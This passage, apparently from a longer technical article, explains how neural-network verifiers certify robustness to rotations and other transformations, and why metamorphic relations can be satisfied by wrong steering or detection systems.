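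In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran DeepG and rewrote it for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. They tested both programs on 100 small CIFAR-10 photographs, 74 of which the network classified correctly without rotation. For 65 of the 100, both programs proved that the network returns the correct class at every angle from −10 to 10 degrees. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image on an ordinary processor, and Super-DeepG took less than 2 seconds on a graphics processor. The property they proved is stricter than the metamorphic relation, which also holds when the network returns the same wrong class at every angle.

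A faster method that represents pixels as intervals certified only 23 of the same photographs, even when it split the range into 10 million pieces. But on a network trained for that method, it certified 63% of photographs in about a second each. The network's training therefore strongly affects what a verifier can prove. Results are also weaker on larger and more varied pictures. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way.

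### Rotating a point cloud

Rotating a point cloud moves each point to new coordinates, with no mixing of pixels. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues used this in 3DCertify, the first verifier for networks that classify point clouds (*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, 2021). They tested it on PointNet, a fairly simple network. Each cloud had 64 points and represented one object, such as a table or an aeroplane.

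| Rotation | Simple intervals | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60° either way, vertical axis | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Up to 10° either way, two axes | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| Up to 5° either way, three axes | 0% | 58.7% |

The percentages are out of the objects that PointNet classified correctly. 3DCertify split the rotations into 2-degree pieces, 60 for the first row. Covering the same range around all three axes would take 60³, or 216,000, pieces.

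Larger point clouds are also harder to verify. PointNet combines the points by taking the largest value of each feature, and the verifier's bounds for this step get looser as the cloud grows. For rotations of up to 3 degrees either way, without splitting, 3DCertify certified 93.5% of objects with 64 points but only 37.1% with 1,024 points, and a full lidar sweep contains more than 100,000.

Training for provability helps here as well, but it lowers accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues allowed every point to move separately by about 1% of the object's size. They could certify none of the 64-point objects with ordinary training and 91.4% with training that used interval bounds, but PointNet's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6% with the latter.

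### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the network on many randomly transformed copies of an image and returns the most common class. Because it treats the network as a black box, the network's size matters much less.

Suppose the transformation adds a random brightness offset, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 20 levels. The network returns "stop sign" for 950 of 1,000 copies. From this sample, a statistician can conclude with more than 99.9% confidence that the true share *p* is at least 92%. If somebody now brightens the original image, the whole distribution of offsets shifts. A shift of 20 levels can lower the share of "stop sign" to 66% at worst, so it remains the most common class. The class can't change for any shift smaller than

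σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) = 20 × 1.41 ≈ 28 levels

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share *p* of the normal distribution below it.

The calculation works because offsets add up. For example, brightening an image by 10 levels and then by 15 is the same as brightening it by 25. This stops being true if the program cuts off values above 255. It isn't exactly true for rotation either, since two rotations of 5 degrees blur the picture more than one of 10, so the proof needs an extra bound on the difference. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, handles several kinds of transformation in one framework. In its experiments, it significantly outperformed earlier methods, or produced the first results where there were none.

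The guarantee is weaker than DeepG's in two ways. It has a small probability of being wrong because it relies on a random sample. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the car would have to use the smoothed classifier. At 1,000 copies per image and 30 images per second, the network would have to run 30,000 times per second. Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing for their work on aircraft because they needed deterministic guarantees.

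### Relations that hold by construction

Developers can also build a network so that it can't violate a relation. If *f* is any steering network and left is positive, they can define

*g*(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *f*(mirror(*x*))) / 2

Suppose *f* returns 4 degrees left for an image and 3 degrees right for its mirror image. Then *g* returns 3.5 degrees left for the first and 3.5 degrees right for the second. Swapping *x* and mirror(*x*) always flips the sign of *g*, so the relation holds for every array of pixels. This guarantee is global and doesn't require a description of road scenes.

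An orbit is the set of all inputs that a group of reversible transformations can produce from one input, such as an image and its mirror image. A classifier can average its scores over an orbit, such as the four quarter-turns of a square picture. PointNet gives the same result for any ordering of the points because it takes the largest values across them, which don't depend on order. Lorenz and colleagues didn't need to certify shifts or changes of size because their program centres and rescales every point cloud before running PointNet on it.

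Most image transformations aren't exactly reversible. For example, shifting the pixel row 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours gives 0, 0, 4, 4, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 instead of the original row. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees blurs it in the same way and also pushes its corners out of the frame, so rotating it back can't restore them. An architecture designed for continuous rotations is therefore only approximately equivariant on real pixels. Even whole-pixel shifts can break the relation when a network keeps only every second value or when objects leave the frame.

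### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The verification competition best shows the current limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The table shows its results on five benchmarks that involve images.

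| Benchmark | Parameters | Change to the image | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Distribution shift | 0.3 to 0.9 million | Learned slant of handwritten digits | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | about 0.07 million | Every pixel by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
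| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Limited change to every pixel | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard the proof is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks alter only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder to verify. MetaRoom is the benchmark closest to a car's camera, but its movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 72 km/h covers in half a microsecond. Hu and colleagues objected in 2022 that existing checks covered only changes that people could barely notice, and this is still true of most of these benchmarks.

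The competition includes a much smaller version of the YOLO object detector, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The relation requires the detector to keep reporting the same object in at least one box when the pixels change slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 tasks. Cohen and colleagues want to verify a detector that finds runways during landing, but so far their method covers only classification.

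The competition now also includes properties that relate two runs of a network. Version 2.0 of its specification language, new in 2026, can describe several runs of one network. Two new benchmarks use it for ACAS Xu, a family of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs each. Ladner and colleagues don't yet describe these benchmarks, but the name of one suggests an order relation. All 50 of that benchmark's tasks had counterexamples. On the other benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 46 tasks and found counterexamples in 4.

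Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proven" every time might score just as well. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall with no incorrect answers. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

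### What the theorem covers

Each certificate in the CIFAR-10 experiment is a theorem about one photograph, one network and one rotation program. It covers every angle from −10 to 10 degrees, including angles that nobody tested. It doesn't cover 11 degrees, a photograph that is both rotated and brightened, or a program that mixes neighbouring pixels differently. It also doesn't cover tilting a real camera, which records new scenery in the corners where the program leaves black. Similarly, a theorem about simulated fog applies to real fog only as far as the simulation is accurate.

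The 65% is an estimate from a sample. The method can probably certify between 56% and 74% of similar photographs, but an engineer can't tell in advance whether it will certify the next one. A car could run the verifier on every new frame, but even Super-DeepG takes almost 2 seconds for a 32-by-32-pixel picture.

Rounding leaves a smaller gap in the proof. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its numbers. If the proved range of the steering angle ends exactly at the tolerance, the network in the car could still exceed it by a rounding error. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly tighter tolerance than required. This margin does not help if the network's angle for the clear image was already wrong.

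## Why satisfying the relations does not make any output correct

A verifier can prove that adding fog to an image never changes a network's steering angle by more than 1 degree, even when the angle for the clear image is wrong by 20 degrees. If the fog leaves the correct angle unchanged, the proof implies that the angle for the foggy image is wrong by at least 19 degrees. Tests and proofs of a metamorphic relation compare a network's outputs with each other, so they cannot detect an error that all of those outputs share.

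### Wrong systems that pass

A program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), because −0 is 0. It also satisfies sin(*x* + 360°) = sin(*x*) and sin(*x*) = sin(180° − *x*), yet it is correct only at multiples of 180 degrees.

In the same way, a car that always steers straight passes every weather and mirror test, and a lidar detector that never reports an obstacle satisfies *O* ⊆ *O*′.

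Systems that find pictures similar to a query picture have the same problem. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) requires the results for an altered query to belong to the original query's category, and describes this as a check without human labels. But somebody has to know that category. If the tester instead compares the results for the two queries, a system can pass by returning the same ten pictures of mugs for every query.

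A system can respond to every detail of the road and satisfy the relations, yet still steer the wrong way. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the correct steering angle, and suppose it satisfies both the fog relation, which limits how much the angle can change when fog is added, and the mirror relation, which requires the angle to change sign when the image is mirrored. A network that always returns −*f*\*(*x*) satisfies them too, because reversing both angles doesn't change the size of their difference, and mirroring still flips the sign. This network passes every fog and mirror test that a perfect network passes, but it steers right on every left-hand bend.

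### One free answer per orbit

*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing systems trained by trial and error, calls metamorphic relations "necessary, but not sufficient" for correctness. When the transformations are reversible, we can work out how much the relations leave undetermined.

Suppose a network satisfies *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *S*(*f*(*x*)) exactly for every transformation *T* in a group. The output for one input then determines the outputs for its whole orbit, meaning every input that these transformations can produce from it. But the relations do not specify what that first output should be, and they do not connect inputs in different orbits. Somebody could therefore choose the output for one input in each orbit almost at random, calculate the rest, and obtain a function that satisfies every relation.

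A metamorphic relation restricts the output for a single input only when the transformation leaves that input unchanged. For example, one relation requires the steering angle to change sign when the image is mirrored. A perfectly symmetrical picture of a straight road is its own mirror image, so the angle must equal its own negative, which is only possible if it is 0. That is correct for a straight road, but the relation also forces an angle of 0 at a perfectly symmetrical T-junction, where the car should turn. Real photographs are almost never symmetrical enough for this to matter.

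Suppose a tester has 10,000 scenes and makes 20 variants of each, and the relations link each scene only to its own variants. The test takes 210,000 runs of the network and 200,000 comparisons. If every comparison passes, the 200,000 variant outputs follow from the 10,000 source outputs, but nobody has checked any source output, so all 210,000 outputs could be wrong. Making 100 variants of each scene would increase the runs to 1,010,000 and still leave all 10,000 source outputs unchecked.

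*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can serve as the oracle for millions of generated tests without any labels. Testing this way takes much less work, but the number of tests does not measure how many answers are known to be correct.

### Transformations that cannot be undone

The orbit argument is weaker for fog, blur and most other weather effects, because they destroy information and nobody can reverse them exactly. Two different clear images *x*₁ and *x*₂ may then lead to the same foggy image *z*. If the network satisfies the fog relation with a tolerance of ε for both, then

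|*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ |*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*z*)| + |*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ 2ε

The relation links two scenes that would otherwise be independent, so fewer answers satisfy it. This helps only if the two scenes have nearly the same correct answer, which is not true of a left-hand and a right-hand bend.

Adding fog that leaves the road visible rarely makes two recorded photographs identical, so in practice a test on 10,000 scenes leaves about 10,000 answers unchecked. A network that steers the wrong way can pass whether or not the transformations are reversible. Inclusion and order relations constrain the outputs even less, since they don't determine the follow-up output even when the source output is known.

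### What a violation proves

If a relation holds for the correct answers, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. For numerical outputs, the size of the violation also gives a minimum error. If the correct steering angle is the same for both images and the two outputs differ by 10 degrees, at least one of them is off by 5 degrees or more, but the tester cannot tell which. The error may be in the output for the original image, because a network may misread a hard shadow on the clear road and steer correctly once the fog has hidden it.

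A majority vote among the 21 outputs for a scene and its variants does not show which outputs are correct either. If the network makes the same mistake in 20 of them, the remaining output may be the only correct one.

### What one label adds

With a human label for the source input, the relation can be used to assess correctness, because the error on a passing follow-up input is at most the source error *a* plus the tolerance ε. If the source error is 0.5 degrees and 20 variants pass at a tolerance of 1 degree, one label is enough to show that none of the 21 errors exceeds 1.5 degrees. If the transformation may also shift the correct answer by up to τ, the limit becomes *a* + ε + τ.

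A label can also show that passing outputs are wrong. If the source output is 6 degrees off, every variant that passes with a tolerance of 1 degree is at least 5 degrees off. A classifier has no tolerance, so one label is enough to tell whether the passing variants are all correct or all incorrect.

The same rule applies to boxes if the tester measures the difference between them as 1 − IoU. Suppose the source box has an IoU of 0.8 with the labelled box, and the follow-up box has an IoU of 0.8 with the source box. The two differences add up to 0.4, so the follow-up box has an IoU of at least 0.6 with the labelled box. With the common cut-off of 0.5 for both comparisons, the differences can add up to 1, so the follow-up box may not overlap the labelled box at all.

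The tester can estimate a classifier's accuracy by labeling a random sample of the 10,000 source images. If the classifier is right on 380 of 400 sampled images, its accuracy on all the source images is about 95%, give or take 2 percentage points. If its answers also never change across the variants, the same estimate applies to all 210,000 images.

### Preserving an accuracy of 33%

A relation can also compare rates. Hu and colleagues derived two requirements of this kind from human vision and illustrated both using the image classifier ResNet50, three photographs and six brightened versions of them.

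ResNet50 correctly classifies one of the three original images and two of the six brightened versions. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets the requirement that brightening must not reduce accuracy. It fails the label-free requirement because it keeps its original answer on only five of the six brightened images, compared with all three of the least altered ones.

If each photograph has two brightened versions, these numbers imply that the only answer that changed was wrong both before and after. ResNet50 therefore meets the first requirement even though two thirds of its answers are wrong, and fails the second because it replaced one wrong class with another. Hu and colleagues say their requirements cover reliability, which they treat as only one aspect of correctness. If a developer also requires 95% accuracy on the original images, the first requirement extends that 95% to the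 altered images.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can satisfy an invariance relation by ignoring changes that should alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image, whether a handwritten digit or an ImageNet photograph, without changing a network's internal activations. They attribute this partly to the usual training objective for classifiers, which does not discourage it enough.

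Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested networks that had been deliberately made robust. They looked for small changes to an input that alter the correct answer but not the network's, the reverse of what most research on adversarial inputs looks for. In one example, they turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels, and robust networks still classified it as a "3".

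To make such images automatically, they rotated or shifted digits of other classes slightly, then used the one closest to the original to work out a small change that might turn the original into another digit. They also made some images by hand. Several people then labelled each result, and a change counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label.

One of the networks came with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, it would return the original image's correct class even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

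| Images within the limit of 0.4 | People changed their label | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made automatically | 37% | 60% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The proof was valid, but the relation was false for these pairs, because a change of 0.4 per pixel can turn one digit into another. The network was wrong because it kept its original answer, as the relation required. At the smaller limit of 0.3, people changed their label for 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones.

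More robust networks disagreed with people more often on these images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this kind of image than ordinary networks.

Experiments on handwritten digits give only limited support for conclusions about cars. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other vision task had networks that were robust to sizeable changes. They argue that photographs have the same problem. As an example, they replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, which by the measure they used changed the picture no more than adding random noise that left the bird in place.

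Ideally, a measure of distance would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new picture by finding the nearest example. So a tester who could say exactly which changes preserve the class of every picture would no longer need the network. Practical relations avoid this problem by covering only a few kinds of change, such as light fog.

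In a car, training on a relation that is slightly too broad could cause excessive invariance. If developers train a lidar detector to ignore small clusters of stray points, it may also ignore the five points from a pedestrian 80 metres away. The detector would still pass every test with stray points.

### Relations that require a change

A tester can catch some of these failures by pairing each invariance relation with one that requires the output to change. Li and colleagues describe a hypothesis by Zhou and others that symmetry and asymmetry are fundamental patterns of metamorphic relations and come in pairs. For the lidar detector, the tester could add a realistic set of pedestrian points on the road and require the detector to report a new obstacle. For a steering network, the tester could make a left-hand bend sharper in a simulator and require the steering angle to move further left.

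The table shows how four wrong steering systems would do, assuming that fog never changes the correct angle.

| System | Fog: same angle | Mirror: opposite angle | Sharper left bend: further left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 degrees | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correct angle plus 5 degrees left | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Opposite of the correct angle | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Twice the correct angle | Pass | Pass | Pass |

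Adding rain, snow and brightness to the fog test would catch none of the four systems, since they all respond to those changes exactly as a perfect system would. The mirror and bend relations catch three of the four because they check different properties.

To catch the last system, the tester has to require a specific change in angle. If the sharper bend needs 3 degrees more, this system adds 6 and fails. If relations of this kind linked every road to every other, only the correct function would satisfy them and the mirror relation. But the tester would then need to know the difference between the correct angles for any two roads, which is almost the same as knowing the angles. A simulator can supply this difference from the shape of the road, but it can usually supply the correct angle too.

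### How close relations come to an oracle

Metamorphic relations were meant to find faults, not to certify single outputs. *From Untestable to Testable* reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used them in practice. The best evidence for their effectiveness comes from an experiment on conventional software in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014), which compared relations directly with an oracle.

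In one experiment, a tool created 4,733 faulty versions of five Java programs, which were 153 to 929 lines long. Each version had one small change to the code, such as a different arithmetic operator. Students with no experience of metamorphic testing received three hours of training, then had 90 minutes per program to write down as many relations as they could. After the trainers removed the invalid ones, 99 relations remained.

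Liu and colleagues used about 1,000 test inputs for each method. Without any oracle, a tester notices a fault only if the program crashes. With an oracle, here the original program, the tester notices every wrong output. If *C* is the number of faulty versions found through crashes alone, *O* the number found with the oracle and *M* the number found with relations, the score is

(*M* − *C*) / (*O* − *C*)

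A score of 0 means the relations were no better than waiting for a crash, and a score of 1 means they matched the oracle.

| Program | Faulty versions | Relations | Average number needed for a score of 0.9 | Score with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Minimising an automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
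| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Covering a set | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Scores could exceed 1 because the relations generated new test inputs, some of which exposed faults that the oracle's inputs had missed. Such scores therefore do not mean that relations are better than an oracle. Individual relations varied widely, with 19 of the 99 scoring at least 0.9 and 14 scoring below 0.1.

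The relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs, which the team had to fix before continuing the experiment. In the matrix program, one line set the wrong element of an array to 1, and 17 of the 22 relations revealed the error.

The numbers of relations needed for a score of 0.9 come from arbitrary selections. Four experienced assessors then sorted the relations into groups of similar ones. Choosing from different groups gave significantly better and steadier results in 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program. Li and colleagues list how many relations are enough for a new program among the open theoretical questions.

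### From small programs to trained networks

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their programs were simple algorithms that needed little specialist knowledge, so the results may not apply to other software. There are more specific reasons to doubt that the results apply to perception.

Liu and colleagues' experiment counted a faulty program as detected if a single test exposed it. Nearly every perception network would be detected within minutes by that standard, but its developers already know that it makes mistakes. They want to know how often it is wrong and on which inputs. A high score in the experiment does not measure what share of a network's wrong outputs the relations would catch.

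Their explanation of why a few relations suffice doesn't transfer well either. They assume that a competent programmer's faulty program is close to the correct one, and compare the two programs to different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *n* or less can agree at no more than *n* points, so a few correct values will probably tell them apart. But each of those checks uses a known correct value, which perception lacks. A relation between outputs can be much weaker. For example, *x*² and *x*² + 1 both satisfy *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*), so testing this relation can never distinguish them.

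The most serious difference between a trained network and a conventional program is that the network tends to repeat its errors on related inputs. In a conventional program, a wrong array element often affects the source and follow-up runs differently, so their outputs no longer match. A network whose training data contained no cyclists with trailers may miss the trailer in sunshine, in fog and in the mirror image, in which case its outputs satisfy the relations but are all wrong.

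The figures from Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya's visual question-answering tests imply that about 40% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers stayed the same under all 27 changes to the image, so the relations did not expose these errors.

Relations can also find errors that labels miss. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared relations with human labels on text tasks. In about 11% of the test groups, the model's answer to the source input matched the label but the relation was violated, so the error was probably in the follow-up answer, which had no label. Some violations were false alarms because the two answers were different but both correct. The 11% figure comes from language tasks and may not hold for cameras, but a perception team with labels only for clear weather also lacks labels for follow-up images in other weather.

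Testers can expose more of the repeated errors by choosing follow-up inputs that give the network better evidence, not just a different appearance. As a car approaches a pedestrian, the pedestrian takes up more of the picture and becomes easier to detect. If the detector reports somebody at 15 metres whom it did not report at 40, the tester can check the earlier frames to see whether that person was already in view. This still doesn't expose a pedestrian whom the detector misses at every distance.
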